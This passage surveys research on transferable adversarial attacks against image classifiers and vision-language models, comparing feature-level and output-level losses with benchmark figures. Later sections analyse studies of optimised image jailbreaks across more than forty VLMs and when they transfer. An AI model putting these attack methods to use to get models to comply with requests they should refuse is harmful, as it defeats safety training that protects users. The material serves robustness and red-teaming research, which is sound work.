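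Averaging works in this example because the texture's gradient changes sign from copy to copy. Wang, Guo and colleagues expected the same in real networks, since dropping random pixels destroys fine detail but preserves an object's shape and general texture. They therefore took instability under masking as a sign that a feature is specific to the surrogate. A feature that only the surrogate uses would still keep its weight if the surrogate used it consistently across masked copies.

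FIA measures its loss at a middle layer, but its weights come from an output score, so it combines feature and output losses. If the attacker used the unmasked gradient, minimising the weighted sum would be a linear approximation to lowering the true class's logit, which is an output attack. The loss also has the same form as ILA's projection onto a guide, with −*w* as the guide. Because the weights depend on a class score, an attacker can compute them for another class. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) uses this for targeted attacks, averaging gradients separately for the target class and the original class.

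### Masking and layer choice

The most direct test of averaging compared three losses at the same layer: plain feature distance, features weighted by the unmasked gradient, and features weighted by the averaged gradient. Attacks using the averaged gradient transferred best in every case, by a large margin. The averaging therefore contributes to FIA's results, which weighting by an output gradient alone doesn't explain.

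Wang, Guo and colleagues then varied the masking with Inception-v3 as surrogate. Using more masked copies helped, with diminishing returns, and they settled on 30 copies. The attack worked best with a 20% to 30% chance of removing each pixel for ordinary victims, but only about 10% for adversarially trained ones, whose training data included adversarial images. At 50%, masking destroyed too much of the image's structure and the attack's success rate fell sharply. The main experiments used 30% for ordinary victims and 10% for adversarially trained ones, settings that require the attacker to know whether the victim has had adversarial training.

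Middle layers again gave the best transfer. Wang, Guo and colleagues suggest that early layers do worse because their features do not yet represent concepts related to the classes. They chose the layer for each surrogate by testing a few candidates, whereas ILA has a rule for choosing the layer that needs only the surrogate. For ResNet-152 they chose the end of the second of four blocks, which also worked best for ILA in the later evaluation by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues.

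### Importance along a path from a black image

A gradient can be a poor measure of importance when a score has levelled off. Suppose a class score rises with a feature's value until both reach 1, then stays at 1 as the feature keeps increasing. If the feature's value on the clean image is 2, the gradient there is zero, although the feature produced the entire score. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) to avoid this problem, which is called saturation.

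NAA measures importance along a straight path from a baseline image, normally plain black, to the clean image. In the example, the feature grows from 0 to 2 along the path. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying that by the feature's total change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole score. In general, the exact attributions of all neurons in a layer add up to the difference between the network's outputs on the clean image and the baseline.

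Computing this exactly would take nearly a million gradient calculations at each point on the path, because every neuron in the layer needs its own. Zhang, Wu and colleagues therefore assumed that the gradients before and after the chosen layer vary independently along the path. The attribution of neuron *j* then simplifies to

$$A_j \approx (F_{\ell,j}(x) - F_{\ell,j}(x')) \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial\, S(x_m)}{\partial F_{\ell,j}(x_m)}, \qquad x_m = x' + \tfrac{m}{n}(x - x')$$

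where *S* is the network's output, *x′* is the baseline and *n* is the number of points, set to 30. This needs only one gradient calculation per point. During the attack, the adversarial image's activations replace those of *x* in the first bracket, the averaged gradients stay fixed, and the search minimises the sum of all the attributions.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues also tried giving positive and negative attributions different weights, and emphasising large or small values with functions such as squares and logarithms. Treating every attribution equally worked best. With that setting, the baseline's activations only add a constant to the loss, which is otherwise the FIA loss with different weights. FIA averages the gradient over masked copies of the picture, while NAA with a black baseline averages it over dimmed copies, from nearly black to full brightness. NAA's better results may come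 from its more accurate measure of importance, or dimming may be a better way of varying the image than masking.

### Transfer rates in the original papers

Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested both attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 10 steps. They generated adversarial images on each of four convolutional surrogates and tested them on the other three and on five adversarially trained models. The table averages each attack's success rate over all pairs of different models.

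| Attack | Undefended victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum, output loss | 46.3% | 20.1% |
| NRDM, plain feature distance | 63.9% | 20.4% |
| FIA | 78.4% | 44.2% |
| NAA | 81.4% | 54.8% |

Plain feature distance beat the output loss only against undefended victims, while the two weighted attacks, FIA and NAA, beat it against both defended and undefended victims. NAA beat FIA in all 32 pairs, but its lead was small on undefended victims. Its lead on defended victims is less certain, because FIA's averages there differ by about four points between the two papers, and the direction of the difference depends on the surrogate.

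Random changes to the input provide part of the same gain, as they did for ILA. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues added two standard techniques to every attack, one of them random resizing and padding, the output loss reached 72% on undefended victims, FIA 85% and NAA 87%. This reduced FIA's lead over the output loss from 32 points to 14. On adversarially trained victims, the lead barely shrank, with the output loss at 28% and FIA at 49%.

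Those five victims were not especially strong defences, though. Zhang, Wu and colleagues also attacked a classifier trained on images generated by PGD, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate and the same added techniques. The five attacks they compared succeeded on 41.5% to 46.8% of images, so importance weights made little difference against this classifier.

The choice of surrogate mattered as much as the loss. In experiments by Wang, Guo and colleagues, FIA fooled the five adversarially trained victims on an average of 43.8% of images with Inception-v3 as surrogate and 83.3% with VGG-16. The momentum attack reached 59.8% with VGG-16, well above FIA with Inception-v3. The researchers suggest that a smaller, simpler surrogate offers the search fewer solutions that work only on that surrogate. Adding input transformations to FIA raised its average to 60.1% with Inception-v3 but lowered it to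 74.1% with VGG-16.

### Importance weights on vision transformers

Both papers used only convolutional networks, and the original importance weights do not carry over well to transformers. In the 2026 comparison by Wang, Ge and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as surrogate, FIA fooled a vision transformer on 12.6% of images, slightly worse than the 14.5% for momentum alone. NAA reached 19.5%. A later variant of FIA that masks patches of various sizes instead of single pixels reached 35.9%, so the choice of mask seems to matter a great deal when the victim has a different architecture.

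Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *TESSER*, used transformers as surrogates and estimated each token's importance from the length of its vector, without using class scores. They report success rates 10.9% higher on convolutional networks and 7.2% higher on transformers than the best earlier method. How much the weights contributed to these gains is unclear, because the method also blurs the perturbed image at each step to remove fine noise. They write that the method preserves the gradients of important tokens and suppresses the rest, but the printed formula multiplies the gradients of long vectors by a smaller factor than those of short ones, so the role of the weights is also unclear.

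The preference for middle layers may not hold for transformers either. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) attacked different layers of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, and found the last layer best and the middle layers worst. However, the victims were classification and segmentation modules that took the output of DINOv2's last layer as input. This gave attacks on that layer an advantage, so the result does not show which layer's attacks would transfer best to a different encoder.

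### Importance weights on the encoders of vision-language models

The attacker of a VLM often has no class label from which to compute weights. *PA-Attack*, by Mei and colleagues, derives the weights from the class token's attention to each patch, which indicates how much that patch contributes to the summary of the picture. The attack multiplies each patch token's term in an embedding loss by that patch's weight. Attention from a middle layer of CLIP gave better weights than attention from the final layer, although the loss uses the encoder's output.

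The weights had little effect. Mei and colleagues attacked LLaVA 1.5 7B with a budget of 4/255 and measured the percentage by which each attack lowered the model's score on two captioning tests and two question-answering tests.

| Attack, 100 steps | COCO | Flickr30k | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without weights | 93.8% | 91.9% | 72.8% | 48.4% |
| With attention weights | 93.7% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 50.9% |

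Recalculating the weights partway through the attack helped more. In a 150-step version that also pushed the tokens towards a dissimilar set of average features, recalculation raised the figure for TextVQA from 81.1% to 86.3% and the figures for the other tests by 2 points or less. The attention had shifted during the attack, which is a problem for any method that, like FIA, computes its weights only once. However, these are grey-box results, so weights that remove surrogate-specific features would help little.

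An importance map computed on one model may not suit a target with an unfamiliar encoder. CLIP's own map overlaps with LLaVA's no more than expected by chance. Zhang, Bai and colleagues got a better match by computing which patches contribute most to the similarity between CLIP's embedding of the image and its embedding of a short caption. This roughly doubled the overlap with LLaVA's map, to 0.223. Hiding these patches also removed more of the keywords from a model's captions than hiding the same number of random patches. The method resembles FIA's, but uses the similarity to a caption instead of a class score.

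The Grounding-Driven Attack uses this map to decide how much each pixel may change. It also pushes the image's embedding away from the caption, pushes all tokens away from their clean values, and puts extra pressure on the patches that match each noun phrase. With one CLIP surrogate, it changed LLaVA's captions on 55.4% of images, Qwen2.5-VL's on 39.0% and InternVL3's on 41.2%, as judged by a model. The best earlier attack in the comparison reached 46.0%, 31.4% and 31.6%. With three CLIP surrogates and random input changes for both attacks, the Grounding-Driven Attack reached 81.7% on GPT-5.4, compared with 63.7% for the earlier attack.

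The comparison may favour the new attack, because its nominal budget of 8/255 is an average over the image. Every pixel gets a fifth of this, and the map distributes the rest. Under the published formula, a pixel with three times the average importance could change by 2.6 times the nominal budget, or about 21/255. Some of the improvement may come from larger changes to the most important pixels, which an attack with a fixed limit for every pixel cannot make.

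*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists FIA and NAA among earlier transfer attacks. Like FIA, it uses averaging, but it does not weight individual features by importance. It averages its embedding loss over several late layers and randomly switches off parts of the surrogate.

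## The logit loss as a competitive output loss

The feature attacks described so far mostly beat output attacks that used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and that often ran for only 10 or 20 steps. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) gave an output attack more steps and a simpler loss, which just raises the target class's logit. They studied targeted attacks on classifiers with a thousand classes, and their attack came close to or beat methods that train extra networks for every target class. Many researchers had believed that only methods requiring heavy computation could make such attacks transfer.

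### Feature-distribution attacks

One of the expensive methods works on middle layers. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, trained a small network for each class at each layer they wanted to attack. Given the surrogate's activations *F*<sub>ℓ</sub> at that layer, the network estimates the probability that they came from an image of that class. The attacker then maximises

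$$p\left(y_{\text{target}} \mid F_\ell(x+\delta)\right) + \eta\, \frac{\lVert F_\ell(x+\delta) - F_\ell(x) \rVert}{\lVert F_\ell(x) \rVert}$$

The first term pulls the features towards those of real target-class images, and the second, weighted by a small constant *η*, pushes them away from the clean features. An earlier attack aimed at the features of a single target picture and rarely succeeded on ImageNet. Modelling the whole class worked better but required a thousand small networks per layer to cover every ImageNet class. With a budget of 16/255, the attack got 15.9% to 30.9% of images classified as the chosen class, compared with 1.3% to 2.9% for cross-entropy with momentum.

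In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (2020), Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues then combined up to five layers and added cross-entropy at the output. This version succeeded on 57.9% of images transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, compared with 3.0% for the momentum attack. They had selected the layers by testing on that same pair, but the gap was also large on VGG-16, which they had not used for selection (43.5% against 1.5%). The momentum attack ran for only 10 steps and made no random changes to the input. Adding the output term to the single-layer version raised success on DenseNet-121 from 19.4% to 40.3%.

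### Why cross-entropy stalls

Let *z<sub>j</sub>* be the logit of class *j* and *t* the target. The target's probability and its cross-entropy loss are

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad L_{\text{CE}} = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating with respect to the target's logit gives −1 from the first term and *p<sub>t</sub>* from the second. The logit loss keeps only the first term:

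$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_t} = -(1 - p_t), \qquad L_{\text{logit}} = -z_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{logit}}}{\partial z_t} = -1$$

With only two classes, the gradients change as follows while the target pulls ahead.

| Target's lead in logits | Target's probability | Gradient size, cross-entropy | Gradient size, logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1 |
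| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 1 |

Once the surrogate is 99% sure of the target, cross-entropy has almost nothing left to gain. But a victim usually responds more weakly to the same image, so a much larger lead on the surrogate may still help. (The token loss on a VLM fades in the same way, since it adds up log-probabilities of this kind.)

Zhao, Liu and Larson attribute the stalling to this fading gradient, but that explanation is incomplete. The update rule they print uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, and its momentum term divides every gradient by its total size. Any factor common to all pixels cancels. Written out for the pixels, the cross-entropy gradient is

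$$\nabla_x L_{\text{CE}} = -(1-p_t)\left( \nabla_x z_t - \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{p_j}{1-p_t}\, \nabla_x z_j \right)$$

The factor in front fades, but it cancels unless the numbers become too small for the computer to represent accurately. The remaining difference is in direction. Cross-entropy raises the target's logit and lowers those of the other classes, mainly the strongest ones, whereas the logit loss only raises the target's.

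A test in the paper's appendix is consistent with this interpretation. The Carlini–Wagner loss also uses logits, but it favors a larger gap between the target logit and the highest other logit. Its gradient need not shrink either, yet it consistently performed worse than the logit loss. Zhao, Liu and Larson suggest that lowering the other logits interferes with raising the target logit.

*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) later found that a long run with the logit loss also raises the logits of other classes, and argued for widening the target's lead over them. A follow-up, *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), adjusts the logits and reports higher success than the plain logit loss, while still taking its target signal from the output. So suppressing the other classes may help if the loss does it in the right proportion.

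### The effect of 300 steps

Zhao, Liu and Larson used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and four types of convolutional network. They combined every loss with momentum, random resizing and padding, and gradient smoothing that imitates small shifts of the image. Resizing and padding was essential, because momentum or smoothing alone barely improved targeted transfer. The table shows how often the victim model predicted the target class.

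| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy, 20 → 300 steps | Logit loss, 20 → 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9% → 42.6% | 29.3% → 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3% → 30.4% | 24.0% → 62.7% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 13.1% → 19.4% | 17.2% → 43.7% |
| VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | 0.5% → 0.1% | 3.6% → 13.2% |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 2.4% → 4.1% | 3.0% → 9.4% |

On the first pair, the losses look almost equal after 20 steps but are 30 points apart after 300. Untargeted attacks need fewer steps because many directions lead to some wrong label. A full 300-step run took about three seconds per image.

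The logit loss also had no advantage in easier tests. When the attacker's ensemble included close relatives of the victim, cross-entropy and the logit loss both succeeded on about 88% of images after 100 steps, but the logit loss was well ahead when the ensemble contained no related architecture. Similarly, cross-entropy did better, by 89.9% to 83.8%, when the target was already the second most likely class for the clean image, while the logit loss led by 52.8% to 25.1% when the target was the least likely of the thousand classes.

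Zhao, Liu and Larson also tested images from an ensemble of all four network types on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. The service returned up to ten labels per image, and a targeted attack counted as successful if the target or a class of similar meaning was among them. Targeted attacks succeeded on 18 of 100 images with the logit loss and 7 with cross-entropy. Untargeted success was the same, with each loss removing the correct label from the list on 51 images.

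Images optimised from random noise, without the budget, showed recognisable features of the target class. This may explain why images made with an output loss can transfer so well: the search can raise the target's logit by building features that other networks also recognise, even though the loss has no term for those features.

### Comparisons with trained attacks

The code for the feature-distribution attack was not yet public, so Zhao, Liu and Larson compared their results with its published results for images with no limit on the perturbation. They used the same number of steps and, like Inkawhich and colleagues, left out momentum. Using momentum makes such images transfer worse.

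| Attack, no budget | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 → VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD baseline used by Inkawhich and colleagues | 10.1% | 6.1% |
| Feature distributions at four layers, plus cross-entropy | 65.8% | 48.1% |
| Cross-entropy with input changes | 69.3% | 54.1% |
| Logit loss with input changes | 84.1% | 74.2% |

Ordinary cross-entropy overtook the feature attack once the search included random resizing and the gradient smoothing. The logit loss then added 15 to 20 points. However, the feature attack did not use the input changes, and might also have improved with them. It also needs fewer steps. Under the usual budget, it reached 57.9% in 10 steps, while the logit loss had reached only 29.3% on the same pair of architectures after 20. This comparison is rough because the two papers used different test images.

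Zhao, Liu and Larson compared the logit loss directly with TTP, which trains an image generator for each target class. At 16/255 with one surrogate, TTP was slightly better on DenseNet-121, by 79.6% to 75.9%. With four ResNets as surrogates, the logit loss was better, by 99.4% to 92.9%, and at 8/255 by 92.6% to 63.2%. TTP's perturbations contain larger, clearer patterns of the target class, which a small budget probably degrades more.

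A feature loss can also supplement the logit loss. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) added a term that makes the features of a random crop resemble those of the whole image. This helped, but only a little when the main loss was the logit loss. The paper attributes the small gain to the logit term dominating, because a logit can grow without limit and the cosine similarity in the added term is bounded.

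Better input transformations have since raised targeted transfer success more than the switch from cross-entropy to logits did. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, L2T, an attack that learns which transformations to apply at each step, ran for 300 steps on ResNet-50. VGG-16 classified 80.5% of the resulting images as the target class, and Inception-v3, which had resisted almost every attack in 2020, did so for 79.4%.

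### Untargeted attacks under equal settings

The most careful test of the same question for untargeted attacks is *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, whose journal version Zhao, Zhang and colleagues published in 2026. They compared 23 attacks and judged that only about half of the comparisons in the original papers had been fair. To correct this, they reduced each attack to its core technique and gave every input-augmentation attack five random copies of the image per step. They ran momentum attacks for 10 steps, after which these began to overfit, and the other iterative attacks for 50 so that they could converge. All single-layer feature attacks used the same middle stage of ResNet-50.

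The table gives success rates at 16/255, with those at 8/255 in brackets. DI is an output attack with random resizing and padding. CDA and GAPF train a generator that produces a perturbation for any image in one pass.

| Attack | Loss measured at | DenseNet121 | Inception-v3 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | output | 79.6% (53.9%) | 43.6% (28.0%) | 21.2% (12.7%) |
| DI | output | 99.0% (91.6%) | 69.8% (46.4%) | 36.9% (20.7%) |
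| ILA | middle layer | 94.5% (77.8%) | 72.3% (45.0%) | 38.3% (19.3%) |
| NAA | middle layer | 96.7% (82.7%) | 85.0% (59.9%) | 55.0% (28.4%) |
| FIA | middle layer | 97.5% (84.1%) | 88.4% (58.4%) | 61.8% (26.2%) |
| CDA | output | 99.2% (45.4%) | 97.8% (34.4%) | 82.1% (15.9%) |
| GAPF | middle layer | 99.6% (93.5%) | 99.2% (49.2%) | 72.5% (22.9%) |

DI beat every iterative feature attack on DenseNet121, the victim most like the surrogate. On the two less similar victims, FIA and NAA clearly beat DI, while ILA did about as well as DI. Among the generators, the feature loss did far better than the output loss at the smaller budget, but at 16/255 the output loss did better on the transformer.

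Several earlier claims did not hold. Later augmentation attacks had seemed to improve on DI only because they averaged over more copies. One of them, using 20 copies, beat DI using a single copy by 68.6% to 65.4%, but DI reached 76.5% when it also used 20. CDA fooled DiffPure, a defence that removes perturbations with a diffusion model, on 62% of images, although the DiffPure paper had reported better robustness than adversarial training.

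FIA's changes were also more visible than DI's under the same pixel budget. On a standard measure of perceived difference, FIA's images scored 0.225, while DI's scored 0.176, about the same as PGD's. This may account for part of FIA's advantage.

The older feature attacks did less well in the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues. ILA, FIA and NAA succeeded on 37.7%, 38.6% and 40.5% of images, averaged over eight ordinary networks (including the surrogate) and five defences, while momentum with cross-entropy succeeded on 38.3%. The best feature attack, BFA, reached 71.6%, but two attacks based on random transformations, L2T and OPS, reached 76.4% and 91.2%. The 10-step limit probably does not fully explain the low rates of FIA and NAA, because both had beaten momentum under the same limit in earlier tests.

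### How much the weak baselines explain

For untargeted attacks, the figures from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues allow a rough estimate. At 16/255, FIA led PGD by 18 points on DenseNet121, 45 on Inception-v3 and 41 on the vision transformer. Replacing PGD with DI removes the whole lead on DenseNet121, 58% of it on Inception-v3 and 39% on the transformer. At 8/255, it removes about 60% of the lead on both Inception-v3 and the transformer. The remaining lead may not come from the layer alone, because FIA also averages its weights over masked copies of the image. AA, which uses plain feature distance, did worse than PGD on DenseNet121, matched it on Inception-v3 and beat it by only 5 points on the transformer.

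For targeted attacks, the feature-distribution attack's lead came entirely from the weak baseline in the one setting where a comparison was possible. In that setting, the attack beat its original output baseline by 56 points on DenseNet-121 and 42 points on VGG-16, but cross-entropy with input changes beat the attack on both models.

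## Image attacks trained on output text across forty open models

On classifiers, an output loss can rival a feature loss if the search runs long enough and varies the image as it goes. A VLM outputs a whole answer, and an attacker can train an image to make a chosen answer likely. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine et al., 2024) tested whether such images transfer, using more than 40 open VLMs. The images were meant to be jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with requests it is supposed to refuse. They worked on every model they were trained against and on almost no others.

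### Design of the study

Most of the models came from Prismatic, a suite of VLMs that share training code but combine different vision encoders, language models and training data. Schaeffer and colleagues added 18 more by pairing six language models with three vision encoders: CLIP, SigLIP, and SigLIP together with DINOv2. Many of these models differ in only one part, so the researchers could check whether sharing a particular part helped an image transfer.

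Their loss is the output loss for a targeted attack, added up over several surrogates and many requests:

$$L(x) = -\sum_{m}\sum_{n} \log p_m\left(y_n \mid T_n,\, x\right)$$

Here *m* indexes the surrogates, and *n* indexes pairs of a request *T<sub>n</sub>* and the attacker's desired answer *y<sub>n</sub>*. The result is a universal attack, a single image meant to work with any request. The search started from either random noise or an ordinary photograph, and the choice made no difference. Schaeffer and colleagues do not state a perturbation budget. The lack of a budget is unlikely to explain a failure to transfer, since targeted attacks on classifiers transferred better without one.

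Each model was tested on requests that were not used in the optimisation. The language model Claude 3 Opus rated the answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to the person asking). The success score is the average rating rescaled to run from 0 to 100%, so 87.5% means an average rating of 4.5, not success on 87.5% of requests. Nonsense earns a low rating, although it would count as a success in many untargeted attacks.

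### One surrogate or eight

Schaeffer and colleagues first attacked 30 models one at a time. Every attack succeeded within 500 steps, whether or not the model's language model had gone through safety training. The resulting images had little or no effect on any other model. Sharing a vision encoder or a language model with the surrogate did not make a victim more vulnerable.

The result for shared encoders is the most informative about where to measure a loss. Training a Prismatic model adjusts only the projector and the language model, so transfer between two models with the same encoder is a grey-box test, and the attack's failure there must arise somewhere after the encoder. In the grey-box tests of *PA-Attack*, by contrast, images optimised on CLIP alone cut LLaVA's captioning scores by more than 90%. Spoiling a caption is much easier than obtaining a particular kind of answer, so the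 two results are not directly comparable.

Attacking several surrogates at once did not improve transfer. For each of three ensembles of eight VLMs, the optimised image worked on all eight and on no model outside the ensemble. Optimisation took about as many steps as for a single model and reached the same loss. The extra surrogates seem to have done very little to rule out images that exploit the peculiarities of one model, which is the reason for adding them.

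Schaeffer and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that there are too many possible images to search. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels can take about 10<sup>1,900,000</sup> forms, while the short text attacks that transfer between language models can take only about 10<sup>100</sup>. The number of possibilities can't be the whole explanation, because an image of 224 by 224 pixels with a budget of 16/255 still has more than 10<sup>228,000</sup> possible versions, and attacks of that kind transfer well between classifiers.

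The choice of attack probably matters too. Schaeffer and colleagues don't list random resizing, padding or similar changes among their settings, and they say that limited computing power kept them from trying more sophisticated attacks. In the classifier tests by Zhao, Liu and Larson, targeted images barely transferred without resizing and padding. The forty-model study is strong evidence about a plain output attack, but a more sophisticated output attack might have transferred better.

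Niu and colleagues had earlier reported that similar images did transfer between open VLMs. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the results differ because of how success was measured. Niu and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it did not begin with one of a list of refusals, so nonsense could pass, and they did not report how often the models complied without an attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave one of the victim models the request from a published example but no image, it produced nearly the same answer. They also saw success rates vary by about 10 points from random sampling alone.

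### Near-identical models

After these failures, Schaeffer and colleagues looked for conditions that should make transfer easier. They took four VLMs that had started with the same encoder, language model and random projector weights. One was trained on a basic dataset and the other three on that dataset plus additional data. An image optimised on the first model raised the scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first model.

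They also attacked a VLM after one pass through its training data and tested the image on later versions of the same model. The effect shrank as training continued. After three passes through the same data, the image produced a score of only about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack.

A third comparison tested transfer between VLMs trained in one stage and in two. In two-stage training, the projector learns alone before it and the language model learn together, while one-stage training starts with the joint learning. An image optimised on a one-stage model had no effect on its two-stage counterpart, although both had started from identical weights. The extra stage, in effect, gives the projector a different starting point for the joint training. Schaeffer and colleagues take this result as a strong sign that transfer depends on how the encoder's output enters the language model.

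Ensembles did help when their models were closely related to the victim. The researchers took nine such models and attacked eight at a time, leaving the ninth as the victim. The scores came close to the maximum for every victim except the two-stage model. Attacking only one or two related models worked less well. An attacker would rarely have eight near-copies of a closed model, and Schaeffer and colleagues have no precise definition of how similar the models must be.

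Work on robots has run into a similar limit. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) attacks robot-control models through the VLMs they were built from. The attack's success fell to near-random on π0.5, whose training had changed a large share of its ancestor's weights. The retraining may not be the only cause, because π0.5 also refines its movements over several steps, which may smooth out a perturbation.

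### Two networks with rotated representations

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose a general explanation for these failures. They distinguish attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its internal activations, and argue that only the first kind should normally transfer. Their proof uses two networks that give the same output for every input but represent the input differently.

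The first network turns an input *x* into a vector *φ*(*x*) with *H* numbers and computes its output as a weighted sum, *f*(*x*) = *w* · *φ*(*x*). The second transforms the representation with an invertible matrix *Q* and adjusts the weights to compensate:

$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde{w} = Q^{\top}w, \qquad \tilde{w}\cdot\tilde{\phi}(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$$

The two networks give the same output for every input, so any change to the input affects both outputs equally. If an attacker instead adds a vector *δ* directly to the representation, the first network's output changes by *w* · *δ* and the second's by *w* · (*Qδ*). These changes are equal only if the transformation *Q* preserves the component of *δ* along *w*.

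A quarter turn in two dimensions makes the difference visible.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of the clean image | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Weights | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Score for the clean image | 3 | 3 |
| Score after adding (−4, 0) to the representation | −1 | 3 |
| Score after a pixel change that moves A's representation to (−1, 1) | −1 | −1 |

Adding (−4, 0) inside network A makes its score negative. Adding the same vector inside network B doesn't change B's score, which depends on the other coordinate. A pixel change that causes the same shift inside A changes both scores equally, because B computes a rotated version of that shift.

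Gupta and colleagues then worked out what happens with a random rotation or reflection. For a perturbation of limited length, the best attack on the first network points along *w*. The share of its effect that carries over to the second network is

$$R = \frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

which is the cosine of the angle between *w* and its randomly rotated copy. It has the same distribution as one coordinate of a random unit vector with *H* dimensions. Its average is zero, because the second network's output is as likely to move in the wrong direction as in the right one. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is

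$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With *H* = 4096, a common width for language models of about seven billion parameters, this is 0.012, so the effect on the second network is typically about 1.2% of the original. Gupta and colleagues derive a bound that puts the chance of at least 10% carrying over in either direction below three in a billion.

The calculation describes an extreme case. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation, and related networks may differ by much less.

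### Perturbations inside real networks

Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, identical except for their random initialization. They searched for a single perturbation that would cause 20 images of one class to be classified as another chosen class. Perturbations added to the pixels worked about as well on the other networks as on the attacked ones, or slightly less well. Perturbations added to the activations of an inner layer still fooled the attacked networks but worked much less well on the others.

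The internal attacks did not transfer better with a larger perturbation or with more surrogates, up to seven. Attacks at the earliest layer tested sometimes transferred a little, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much there. The pixel attack was tested under easy conditions, since the victims had the same architecture as the surrogates and the perturbation budgets were large. The smallest budget was 0.25, or about 64/255 if measured on the ordinary pixel scale.

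Gupta and colleagues got a similar result with language models. They optimised 80 vectors to place in front of a request, then inserted them into other models of the same width. The vectors mostly had no effect on independently developed models but often worked on different fine-tuned versions of one Llama model. In the layer the researchers compared, the average cosine similarity between representations was above 0.9 for the fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 for the independent models.

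For VLMs, they optimised a perturbation to an image's representation after the projector, using only the language model that follows. This perturbation did transfer to other VLMs. The result seems at first to conflict with their explanation, because projector outputs had low cosine similarity for every pair of VLMs. Similarity rose only in the final layer of models that shared a language model.

The proof suggests that these findings may be compatible, because whether an added vector transfers depends on how the rest of the network processes it, not on where the clean image's representation lies. Two VLMs built on the same language model could process an added vector similarly even if their projectors map the same photograph to distant representations. But the experiment bypasses the projector, which an attacker who can only submit images to the victim model cannot do.

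### Embedding matching changes pixels

Embedding matching can succeed even if attacks in representation space fail, because the attacker changes pixels and uses the surrogate's embedding only to decide how to change them. The victim receives an ordinary image and computes its own embedding from it. ILA, FIA and the other feature attacks on classifiers also change only the image. Gupta and colleagues instead add a vector inside the surrogate and then add the same vector inside the victim.

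In the proof's terms, all of these are input attacks. If one encoder's embeddings are an exact rotation of another's, then embedding matching transfers perfectly between them, because a rotation leaves every angle unchanged:

$$\cos\left(Q^{-1}e(x+\delta),\; Q^{-1}e_{\text{target}}\right) = \cos\left(e(x+\delta),\; e_{\text{target}}\right)$$

The altered image is then exactly as far from the target picture in the victim's embedding space as in the surrogate's. The attacker doesn't need to know the rotation.

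Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, proved a related result for simple linear networks. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features can't all be at right angles and changing one also affects others. They showed that two models whose features differ only by a rotation or reflection have the same best attack directions in the input. These directions depend on the angles between a model's own features, because the angles determine which features interfere.

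In small trained networks, transferred attacks succeeded more often as those angles became more alike. They succeeded 5% of the time when the training data left the arrangement of features mostly to chance, 33% when correlations in the data fixed part of it, and 98% when the correlations forced nearly the same arrangement on every network. The study's image classifiers also developed similar patterns of interference from different random starts, but these success rates were measured only on the small networks.

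Gupta and colleagues measured average cosine similarity, which compares the two models' vectors directly, so a rotation can reduce it to nearly zero. They also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among many images within each model and ignores rotations. After the projector, CKA was high for some groups of VLMs even though cosine similarity was low. CKA is the more relevant measure for an attack on pixels, so low cosine similarity alone does not explain why the image jailbreaks failed.

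### Whether images act like internal perturbations

Gupta and colleagues suggest that, for a VLM, text is the real input and an image is more like a direct intervention on the activations. They base this analogy on the fact that the language model receives an image as visual tokens instead of words. If the analogy holds, it would explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer between VLMs while text jailbreaks often succeed.

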